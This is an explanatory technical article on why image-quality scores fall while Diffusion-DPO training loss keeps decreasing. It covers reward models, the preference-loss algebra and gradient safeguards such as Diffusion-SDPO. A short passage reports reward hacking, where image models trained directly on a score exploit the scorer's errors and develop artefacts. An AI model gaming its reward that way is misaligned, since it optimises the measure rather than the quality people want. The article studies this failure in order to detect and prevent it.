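# Over-optimisation in text-to-image alignment: why image scores can fall while the training loss keeps decreasing

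## Text-to-image models, alignment training and the scores used to judge it

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then add a stage called alignment training, which uses a smaller set of data on which pictures people prefer, so that the model's output follows the prompt more closely and looks better. Over-optimisation means continuing this training past the point where further improvement of the training objective makes the images worse.

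Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) documented the effect in *Diffusion-SDPO*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model. They trained it with Diffusion-DPO, which learns from pairs of images in which a person preferred one to the other. The loss falls as the gap widens between the model's improvement on the preferred images and its improvement on the rejected ones. Over 2,000 training steps, this gap widened as intended. They also generated images for test prompts and scored them with HPSv2 and PickScore, two networks that predict human preference. Under longer training, both scores rose early and then flattened or fell, while the images developed saturated colours and texture artefacts. Monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed a reason to stop training.

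Image scores can fall while the training loss keeps decreasing because the two are measured on different images. The training program computes the loss on stored images to which it has added noise, while the scores are computed on new images that the model generates from scratch.

### How the models learn to make images

Most text-to-image models today are diffusion models, which learn to undo a gradual corruption of images into noise. In each training step the program takes a captioned image $x_0$, draws a noise level $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

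$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a low $t$ leaves the picture almost intact and a high $t$ leaves little but noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the level $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise actually added, and ordinary training lowers the average of this error over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

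$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The software makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and applying the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

Flow matching, the basis of newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image and $x_1$ is the noise. The network predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The error is a squared difference, as in diffusion models, so researchers could adapt preference training from diffusion to flow matching, as *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as views of the same underlying process.

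Denoising error measures how well the model fits given images. It is only indirectly related to the quality of the images the model generates from pure noise over dozens of denoising steps. *Preconditioned Flow Matching* (2026) describes a common pattern in ordinary training, where the loss flattens long before the quality of generated samples stops improving. In over-optimised alignment training, the loss keeps decreasing while the images get worse.

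### Preference pairs and the ways of training on them

Text-to-image models are trained on captioned images from the web, which are a noisy guide to what users want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs, unattractive composition and harmful content among the resulting problems. Alignment training is now an ordinary part of building these models. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 was aligned with Diffusion-DPO, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024).

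The usual data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two images made for it and a record of which one a person preferred. The best-known public collection is *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). It was gathered through a web application in which people typed their own prompts and chose the better of two images or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one for the next comparison. The version used in the paper's experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. A second release has about 900,000 pairs over some 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025). The dataset is still used, for example in *Personalize at Test Time* (2026). *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that 34.9 per cent of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that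 occurs more than 50 times.

Most methods keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before alignment began. Some images are harder to denoise than others, so the difference between the trained model's error and the reference model's error on the same image is a better measure of whether training has helped than the raw error. Many methods also keep the trained model close to the reference model by penalising drift, the distance between the two models' output distributions.

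Preference losses such as Diffusion-DPO use the stored image pairs and reward the model for improving more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Contrastive caption losses reward the model for denoising an image better with its own caption than with a mismatched one. One example is SoftREPA, introduced in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025), which leaves the model frozen and trains only a few extra vectors placed in front of the text representation.

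Direct reward training uses images the model generates during training instead of stored pairs. A scoring network rates the images, and the training program adjusts the model to raise the ratings. Xu and colleagues proposed ReFL, in which the program estimates the finished picture from a randomly chosen late denoising step, scores it and passes the gradient of the score back into the model. They chose late steps because ImageReward's scores did not distinguish good generations from bad ones before roughly step 30 of 40. Flow-GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, needs no gradient from the scorer. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the program draws a group of images for each prompt, compares each image's reward with the group's mean and makes the higher-scoring images more likely. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that several of these methods, including ReFL and policy-gradient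 training, share one mathematical form even though they were derived separately.

### What the image scores measure

An image-reward model is a network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depends on the difference between their scores $r$, and trains the network to make the observed choices likely:

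$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The formula uses only differences in score between images for the same prompt. A score therefore has no natural unit, and comparing two models on identical prompts is safest.

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all follow this plan with different judges. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. They used these to fine-tune BLIP, a network pre-trained on images and text. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. CLIP is a network that places images and texts in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. HPSv2 also starts from CLIP. Wu and colleagues trained it on hired annotators' rankings of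 photographs and images from several generators, and used ChatGPT to remove the style words from many of the prompts.

The other two common scores were not trained on choices between images for the same prompt. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, a score of the same name designed for judging captions. It measures how well an image and a text match by taking the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of them, setting negative values to zero and multiplying the rest by 2.5. The second, the LAION aesthetic score, is based on the image alone. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) trained small models on CLIP's image representations to predict how much people said they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10.

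The table shows how often each score is higher for the image that people preferred, as a percentage of image pairs. Random guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues measured the figures in the ImageReward and HPD v2 columns (HPD v2 is the dataset behind HPSv2). The Pick-a-Pic figures come from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Score | What it learned from | Uses the prompt | ImageReward pairs | HPD v2 pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs |
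|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Web images with captions | Yes | 57.1 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| LAION aesthetic score | Ratings of single images | No | 57.4 | 76.8 | 50.9 |
| ImageReward | Rankings by trained annotators | Yes | 65.1 | 74.0 | 64.6 |
| PickScore | Choices by users of a web application | Yes | 62.9 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| HPSv2 | Rankings by hired annotators | Yes | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |

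PickScore is the most accurate on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 is the most accurate on HPD v2, each on the kind of data it was trained on. Wu and colleagues also tuned HPSv2's training settings for accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, which inflates its 83.3% accuracy there. The aesthetic score does better than ImageReward on one dataset and no better than chance on another. Much of what these networks learn is evidently one group of judges' preferences among one set of images.

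People also disagree about images, which limits how accurately any score can predict their preferences. Two annotators agreed on 65.3 per cent of ImageReward pairs and 78.1 per cent of HPD v2 pairs. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices, including ties, with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts. But the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the original users had in mind.

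All five scores are imperfect proxies for human judgement. Ba and colleagues showed, for example, that those built on CLIP and BLIP tend to give lower scores to pictures with more detail than the prompt mentions. Researchers still use them. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) trains on HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, and evaluates with PickScore, ImageReward and the newer UnifiedReward. New reward models are now often compared with HPSv3. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that its model, trained on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, was more accurate on four benchmarks. The paper also tests each of the two as a training reward, with otherwise matched settings. The image model trained with DiT-Reward seemed stronger on image structure, while the one trained with HPSv3 seemed better at following the prompt.

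### Loss, reward and human judgement

Papers on alignment training report four easily confused quantities, including the training loss and the validation loss. The optimiser lowers the training loss, which is computed on the training data. The validation loss uses the same formula on data kept out of training. It can reveal memorisation, because a model that has only fitted its training pairs will stop improving on new ones. However, it cannot reveal that the formula is a poor guide to image quality. If a model widens the gap between preferred and rejected images in a preference loss by getting worse at rejected images in general, the gap can also widen on held-out pairs, and the validation loss can keep falling.

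Validation reward requires the model to generate. *SPROUT* (2026) gives a clean definition: for a set $Q$ of prompts that do not occur in training, produce an image $x_q$ for each prompt $q$ and average the scores of a judge $R'$,

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} R'(x_q, q).$$

A trained model's images can be scored with the reward model used in training or with a different one, and the choice affects the result. On one set of prompts, Fu and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trained model scored higher on 76 per cent of prompts by PickScore, 64 per cent by ImageReward and 58 per cent by CLIP.

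The other three stand in for human judgement, which costs the most to collect. After validation rewards had risen steadily, *Z-Reward* (2026) ran a blind human comparison on the same held-out prompts, and the raters also preferred the trained model. Rewards and human judgement do not always agree. In its experiments, *SEE-DPO* (2024) examined images from late in training and found that quality kept declining while the reward values rose.

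### The score as a check and the score as a target

The meaning of a change in an image score depends on whether the score was used in training. Fu and colleagues trained their model on stored pairs and used HPSv2 and PickScore only to rate the results. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement and adds human ratings of realism, aesthetic quality, similarity to the text and overall preference. When a score is used only as a check, no gradient has pushed the model towards images whose flaws the score misses, so a falling score is fair evidence that the images have got worse. The cause must then be the preference loss or the data.

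Direct reward training optimises the score itself, so a higher score may reflect either better images or reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that images from Flow-GRPO eventually developed grid-like artefacts that faded in and out during training. The authors infer that their combined reward penalised the artefacts, but only weakly.

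Researchers who train on a score therefore usually reserve other scores for evaluation. *Precise* (2026) trains on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 and reports ImageReward, UnifiedReward and the aesthetic score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trains on the aesthetic score and uses CLIPScore and ImageReward to check for over-optimisation, which is sensible because the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots two curves from a single reward model, one for the samples drawn during training and one for the full model as people would use it, because the training samples come from a modified generation procedure.

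Some experiments fall between the two arrangements. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) used PickScore both to help select the training pairs and as one of the evaluation scores. It also repeated the experiment on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs to test whether this overlap explained the gains. The overlap did not explain them, since on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the method produced the image with the highest ImageReward score on 28.7 per cent of prompts, against 23.1 per cent for the matched baseline.

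A weaker form of the same overlap is harder to avoid. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and Diffusion-DPO and many of its successors use the same dataset. A higher PickScore after such training partly means that the scorer and the image model were fitted to the preferences of the same group of users. ImageReward and HPSv2 use other annotators and largely other prompts, so a gain or loss that also appears in their scores is more convincing.

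## What the preference loss measures

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) needs no separate reward model. Its loss is derived from an assumption about how people choose between images, and it compares four denoising errors. Lai et al. give the full derivation.

### From a choice between images to a loss

The derivation begins with the assumption behind image-reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model. With a hidden reward $r(c,x)$ in place of a network's score, a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ with probability

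$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big).$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

Alignment training aims for a model $p_\theta$ whose images earn a high reward and which stays close to the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(c,x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

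The KL divergence measures drift, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it. For a fixed reward, this problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)$$

The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by a factor that grows with the reward. The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models in 2023, solved this equation for the reward:

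$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Every model therefore implies a reward, namely the one for which it would be the ideal solution. When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, $Z(c)$ cancels, because both images share a prompt. What remains is a loss that depends only on the trained model and the reference model. Let $\Lambda_\theta(c,x)$ be an image's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

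$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Lambda_\theta(c,x^w) - \Lambda_\theta(c,x^l)]\big).$$

A language model can compute the probability of a given text, but a diffusion model has no practical way to do the same for an image, because it would have to add up the probabilities of countless sequences of noisy intermediate images that could lead to it. Wallace and colleagues therefore applied the formula to whole denoising paths, from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. The probability of a path is the product of its single-step probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term for each step.

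That sum still takes too much computation, since $T$ is in the hundreds or thousands. It also requires the paths by which the model would have arrived at a stored image, and these have no closed form. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function such as $-\log\sigma$ at an average is never larger than the average of its values. One use of the inequality moves the average over paths outside the loss, and another replaces the sum over steps with $T$ times the term for a single randomly drawn step. The training program adds noise to the stored image, as in ordinary training, instead of reconstructing the model's own path to it.

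Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and the trained model and the reference model use the same variance. The log-probability of a Gaussian depends on the squared distance from its mean, so the log-ratio for one step becomes a difference of squared errors. Let $e_\theta^w$ be the trained model's denoising error on the noised preferred image, $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ the reference model's error on it, and $e_\theta^l$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^l$ the same errors for the rejected image. The final loss, which Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give in an equivalent form, is

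$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(s\,m), \qquad m = (e_{\text{ref}}^w - e_\theta^w) - (e_{\text{ref}}^l - e_\theta^l).$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and the scale $s$ is the product of $\beta$, the number of steps $T$ and a weight that most implementations keep constant. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions 2,500 as an example of the size of $s$ in practice. The paper also derives the loss for flow matching by replacing the deterministic sampling process with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. The formula keeps the same form, but velocity errors replace noise errors.

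### The same loss from different changes

The loss depends on the four errors only through the margin. The table covers one image pair at one noise level, with a scale of 100 and reference errors of 0.100 on the preferred image and 0.110 on the rejected one. It shows the start of training and four states that training might reach. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

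| State of the model | Preferred error | Rejected error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on preferred, worse on rejected | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.004 | 0.513 |
| Better on both | 0.094 | 0.108 | 0.004 | 0.513 |
| Worse on both | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.004 | 0.513 |
| Worse on both, far worse on rejected | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.127 |

The loss depends on the difference between the change in a model's error on the preferred image and the change in its error on the rejected image. Three different models have the same loss of 0.513, although one of them has become worse at denoising both images. The model with the lowest loss in the table has also become worse on the preferred image, where its error rose by 0.005, but its error on the rejected image rose by 0.025.

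Du, Gong and colleagues (2025, *Reg-DPO*) saw DPO training of video models collapse into grid-like blur. They argue that a loss that constrains only the gap between two errors allows both to grow. *PrefPI* (2026) describes a related failure in which Diffusion-DPO lowers its loss by raising the error on rejected samples instead of improving the preferred ones. In image models, Fu and colleagues found that the rejected-image term can also raise the error on the preferred image.

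The margin can also widen while the rejected image becomes more likely, if the preferred image gains more. Wu, Huang and colleagues observed this in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (2025) with D3PO, a related method that trains on the model's own images, ranked by a reward model. They tracked the log-ratio of the rejected sample's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the reference model. This ratio kept rising whether they trained on an aesthetic score, image compressibility or ImageReward. They consider this a risk because rejected samples may contain violent or distorted content.

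The RDPO method adds a penalty intended to keep rejected samples from becoming more likely than they were under the reference model. On prompts about animals, the penalty raised the aesthetic score from 7.28 to 7.80 and ImageReward from 1.39 to 1.48, while HPSv2 fell from 28.57 to 28.42. These scores were also the training targets, so the gains are weaker evidence of better images. The penalty would not help in the case in the last row of the table, where the rejected image has become less likely and the damage is to the preferred one.

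### Why the loss has no finite minimum

The function $-\log\sigma(s\,m)$ falls towards zero as the margin grows, but never reaches it. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) notes that for a dataset with a single comparison, minimising the loss means increasing the score difference without limit. The same holds for a larger dataset if the network can separate every pair, meaning that it can keep widening all the margins together. In both cases the loss has no minimum, because widening the margins further always lowers it.

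The two images contribute unequally to this growth. A squared error cannot fall below zero, so in the example the preferred image can add at most 0.100 to the margin. In practice it adds less, because no network can recover the exact noise from a noisy picture. The error on the rejected image, however, can increase without limit. Past a certain point, the loss can only keep falling if the model gets worse at denoising the rejected images.

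If the dataset recorded disagreement between judges, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin. For example, if 70 of 100 people preferred one image of a pair and the dataset recorded every vote, the average loss would be lowest at a predicted probability of 70 per cent, which is a margin of about 0.0085 at a scale of 100. With one recorded vote per pair, the best predicted probability is 100 per cent, which requires an infinite margin. Some other losses, such as IPO's squared loss, set a finite target for the margin instead.

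Yang and colleagues compared training on image pairs that were harder and easier to separate. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the second release of Pick-a-Pic, in which most pairs differ only slightly in PickScore, and on a subset of 0.5 per cent of the pairs, chosen for large PickScore differences and for the quality and variety of the prompts. On the full dataset the loss converged poorly and at some points rose. On the subset it fell quickly, and PickScore also improved faster. PickScore had helped to select the data, but human annotators also preferred a larger model, SDXL, after training on a filtered subset. A rapidly falling loss can therefore accompany better images, at least in a short run such as the 1,000 steps used for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

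No real run reaches an infinite margin, because the updates weaken as the margin grows. Li and colleagues show that each update combines ordinary training on the preferred image with reversed training on the rejected one, and multiplies both by the same weight:

$$w = s\,\sigma(-s\,m)$$

At a scale of 100, the weight starts at 50 and falls to about 12 by the last row of the table. The preferred image now has a higher error than at the start, yet the pressure to reduce that error is less than a quarter as strong. At a scale of 2,500, the weight falls much more sharply, and a margin of only 0.004 cuts it to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value.

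Li and colleagues regard this rapid decay as premature convergence, in which the model stops refining details too early. Du and colleagues connect it with a sudden drop in the loss. They attribute the drop to both errors rising while the gap between them widens. The two accounts emphasise different problems, but in both the weight depends only on the margin, so small gradients are not evidence that the model fits the preferred images well.

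### How beta changes the value of the loss

The loss depends on the product of scale and margin, so its value means little without the scale. If the same model, producing the same images, has a margin of 0.004 on a pair, its loss is 0.673 at a scale of 10, 0.513 at a scale of 100 and about 0.00005 at a scale of 2,500.

In the derivation, $\beta$ penalises drift, so a smaller $\beta$ should let the model move further from the reference model. In the finished loss, $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separated these effects in language models. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, Qwen3-4B drifted by 0.04 per token in KL divergence at a $\beta$ of 0.0005, by 0.83 at 0.002 and by 0.54 at 0.01. At the smallest $\beta$, the updates were so weak that the model barely moved.

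Kruzhilov also compared pairs of runs with different values of $\beta$, adjusting the learning rate to keep its product with $\beta$ the same. In the pair trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, $\beta$ was 0.01 in the first run and 0.02 in the second. From the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data), their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, while the first run's drift was 2.9 to 4.1 times as large. After six epochs, the losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, and the KL divergences were 0.814 and 0.278 per token. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, were about 14 percentage points apart.

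Equal losses imply roughly equal products of $\beta$ and margin, so the run with half the $\beta$ needs about twice the margin. The resulting difference in drift varies. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, it was about tenfold in a comparison with a single random seed. On a third dataset, HH-RLHF, the paired runs matched less closely, with validation losses that differed by up to 0.03 early in training, and their drift differed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1.

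These experiments used language models of up to about four billion parameters and trained only small added sets of weights, so the ratios need not carry over to image models. The algebra still applies, because Diffusion-DPO has the same product inside the same function. Two image-model runs with different values of $\beta$ can have matching training and validation losses but be at very different distances from the reference model, so it is a mistake to choose $\beta$ by the lowest validation loss.

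### Further gaps between the loss and the images

Even if the two errors were reported separately, they would only partly indicate image quality. Training measures them at one random noise level at a time. During generation, a small mistake in a picture's layout at high noise can carry through all the later steps, but the loss doesn't account for this accumulation. The usual constant weight also treats equal changes in error alike at every noise level, whatever their effect on the finished picture. Yang and colleagues, who give a shorter derivation, obtain the constant-weight form by approximating a noise-dependent factor as 1.

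The two uses of Jensen's inequality add another gap, since each replaces the loss on whole paths with something at least as large. Consider a path of two steps whose scaled margins, $s\,m$, are 3 and −1. The loss on the whole path is computed from their average, 1, and equals 0.313. The training program instead averages the losses of the separate steps, 0.049 and 1.313, and gets 0.681. If training changed both margins to 1, the computed loss would fall from 0.681 to 0.313 while the loss on the whole path stayed the same. Adding noise to the stored image is a further approximation, so the computed loss is not strictly an upper bound.

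A person's choice between two finished images also gives little information about the individual denoising steps. According to Wu, Huang and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO assume that the preferred image was better at every noise level, which earlier work had shown to be false in some cases. The later methods SPO and TailorPO instead estimate the finished image from each noisy one and score the estimate. Wu, Huang and colleagues argue that this is also biased, because the score is a Q-value in reinforcement learning terms, the expected final reward given everything that has happened so far, whereas a single step's contribution is the change in that value.

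Suppose one step lowers the expected reward of an image from 0.6 to 0.5, while the corresponding step for another image raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. Comparing the values after the step favours the first image, although only the second step was an improvement. RDPO instead ranks steps by the estimated change in expected reward. Compared with a TailorPO variant, this ranking alone raised the aesthetic score from 6.96 to 7.28 on the animal prompts and from 5.58 to 5.71 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The aesthetic score was again the training target.

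The stored images may not resemble what the model now generates. DPO does not require its pairs to come from the reference model, although Lai and colleagues point out, in discussing reward models, that pairs from models close to the one in training make the learned reward more reliable for the images that model produces. As the model changes, it may start to produce images unlike any in the stored pairs, and the loss contains no term for them. The DPO baseline in *PrefPI* reduces this mismatch by generating and ranking a new batch of samples at every iteration, which adds computation. It still needed a cap on the rejected-sample term for stability.

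Minimising the loss exactly would not remove every problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the case where no model in the trainable family matches the true reward exactly. DPO then finds the closest reward the family can express, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. The paper proves that the resulting model can reverse some preferences, or even have a lower average reward than the model before training. The weighting matters for Pick-a-Pic, where some prompts recur many times. If the model cannot satisfy all the preferences at once, those prompts disproportionately influence which preferences it satisfies.

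## How pushing away rejected images damages preferred ones

The preferred and rejected images pass through the same network, so a change to the weights that raises the error on the rejected image can raise the error on the preferred one too.

### When a single step raises both errors

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred image's error, meaning the direction in which a change to the network's weights $\theta$ raises that error fastest. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected image. One step of Diffusion-DPO moves the weights by

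$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_w - g_l),$$

where $\eta$ combines the learning rate with the weight that the two terms share. For a small step, each error changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta e^w \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta e^l \approx \eta\,\big(\lVert g_l\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative, and pushing the rejected image away also helps the preferred one. If they point in similar directions, the push cancels part of the improvement. The preferred error rises when

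$$g_w\cdot g_l > \lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected image's gradient to be longer. Subtracting the two changes gives the change in the margin, $\eta\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. To first order, every step therefore widens the margin, whether it helps or harms the preferred image.

The table gives four examples in which the preferred image's gradient has length 1. The changes are in units of $\eta$, and the cosine measures how closely the directions agree.

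| Length of rejected gradient | Cosine | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.15 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.40 | +3.40 | +3.80 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.60 | +2.40 | +1.80 |

In the last row both errors rise, yet the margin grows more than four times as fast as in the second row, where the preferred image improves.

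The directions are likely to be similar because the two images share a prompt and the training program adds noise to them at the same level. The original Diffusion-DPO code even adds the same noise to both, as Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) point out in *DenseDPO*.

Fu and colleagues derived the condition and plotted the errors on preferred and rejected images separately while training Stable Diffusion 1.5. Under Diffusion-DPO, both errors tended to rise relative to the reference model as the margin widened. The error on preferred images also drifted upwards under another preference loss, DMPO. They did not report this drift for a third loss, DSPO, which gives the preferred image more weight as training proceeds. The curves are consistent with the derivation but do not prove it, because steps too large for the first-order approximation could also raise both errors.

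### Why the push grows during training

The last row of the table depends on the rejected image having the longer gradient. *Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang et al., 2026) explains why training tends to produce this imbalance. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the model's prediction is proportional to the prediction's distance from its target. The preferred image's error is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the prediction, so its gradient shrinks as training moves the prediction towards the bottom. The rejected image's error has a minus sign in the loss, which turns the bowl into a dome. Training moves the prediction down the side of the dome, away from the target, so the gradient grows with every step.

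Suppose each step reduces the distance to the preferred target by 10 per cent and increases the distance to the rejected target by the same percentage. After 20 steps, the first distance is 12 per cent of its initial value and the second is 673 per cent. If the two gradients started at equal length, the rejected one is now about 55 times as long. Real predictions interact and do not change at such steady rates, but the rejected gradient still grows relative to the preferred one.

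The two terms share a weight that falls as the margin widens, which slows this process. But the weight multiplies both gradients equally, so it does not change their ratio. Optimisers such as AdamW also divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient size, which partly compensates when the gradients shrink overall.

Meng and colleagues encountered the problem while training models to produce better paintings. They worked with experts to define 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes, such as good and bad composition, and used an automated annotator to label 10,277 paintings. They then trained an auxiliary model on these paintings. Given a noisy painting, this model makes two noise predictions, one steered towards the painting's positive attributes and one towards its negative attributes. Their method, Complex Preference Optimization (CPO), uses these predictions in the Diffusion-DPO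 loss as the preferred target $z^w$ and the rejected target $z^l$. CPO therefore compares two targets for one noisy image, whereas Diffusion-DPO compares two images.

In the first version of CPO, the rejected term dominated training and the preferred term did not converge consistently. Meng and colleagues replaced the push away from $z^l$ with a pull towards a new target on the opposite side of the current prediction $\epsilon_\theta$:

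$$z^{\text{new}} = \epsilon_\theta + \lVert \epsilon_\theta - z^w\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_\theta - z^l}{\lVert \epsilon_\theta - z^l\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the original direction, directly away from the rejected target. The factor in front of it makes the new target as far away as the preferred target, so the two gradients have the same length. The program treats $z^{\text{new}}$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

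With this change, the loss curves became much smoother, but the effect on image scores was mixed. On SDXL, HPSv2 rose from 0.292 to 0.304 and ImageReward from 0.926 to 0.931, while PickScore fell from 0.2088 to 0.2083. The annotator found 5.18 negative attributes per image, down from 5.21. The paper's human study compared CPO with other methods and did not test the stabilisation separately, so the main evidence for it is smoother training.

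The stabilised model also moved closer to both targets, including the one it was supposed to avoid. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve the ideal separation, in which the fit improves on the positive target and worsens on the negative one. Equalising the gradients in this way also does not strictly guarantee that the preferred error will not rise, because the first-order condition concerns gradients with respect to the weights, whereas CPO equalises gradients with respect to the prediction. Backpropagation to the weights can scale the preferred and rejected gradients by different amounts.

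### Limiting the rejected image's gradient

Fu and colleagues' method, Diffusion-SDPO, uses the first-order condition directly. It multiplies the rejected image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$, chosen so that the preferred error should not rise. When the dot product is positive, this requires

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}.$$

In the last row of the first table, the limit is 1/1.6, or 0.625. At that value the preferred error stays level, and at any smaller value it falls. When the dot product is zero or negative, pushing away the rejected image doesn't raise the preferred error, so no limit is needed.

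Computing the limit exactly requires separate gradients for all the network's weights. In one test this increased the time for a training step from 183 to 314 seconds and peak memory by 11 per cent. The standard version of Diffusion-SDPO therefore uses the gradients with respect to the network's outputs, $h_w$ and $h_l$, which are simply the prediction errors on the two images:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert h_w\rVert^2}{h_w\cdot h_l}$$

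The program clips the result to between 0 and 1, and uses 1 when the dot product is not positive. The slack $\mu$, also between 0 and 1, leaves a safety margin for the difference between output gradients and weight gradients. This version took 184 seconds per step.

With the safeguard, the preferred error on Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped early and stayed low. The rejected error also fell, but by less, so the margin still widened. This supports the gradient explanation better than the original curves do, because changing only the strength of the rejected image's gradient removed the rise in the preferred error.

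The next table shows average ImageReward scores on the HPSv2 test prompts. Before alignment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.05 and SDXL scored 0.90.

| Training loss | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, with safeguard | SDXL, original | SDXL, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| DSPO | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| DMPO | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard helped most with the two losses under which the error on preferred images had risen. For Diffusion-DPO, it also raised HPSv2 from 0.274 to 0.283 and PickScore from 0.213 to 0.217.

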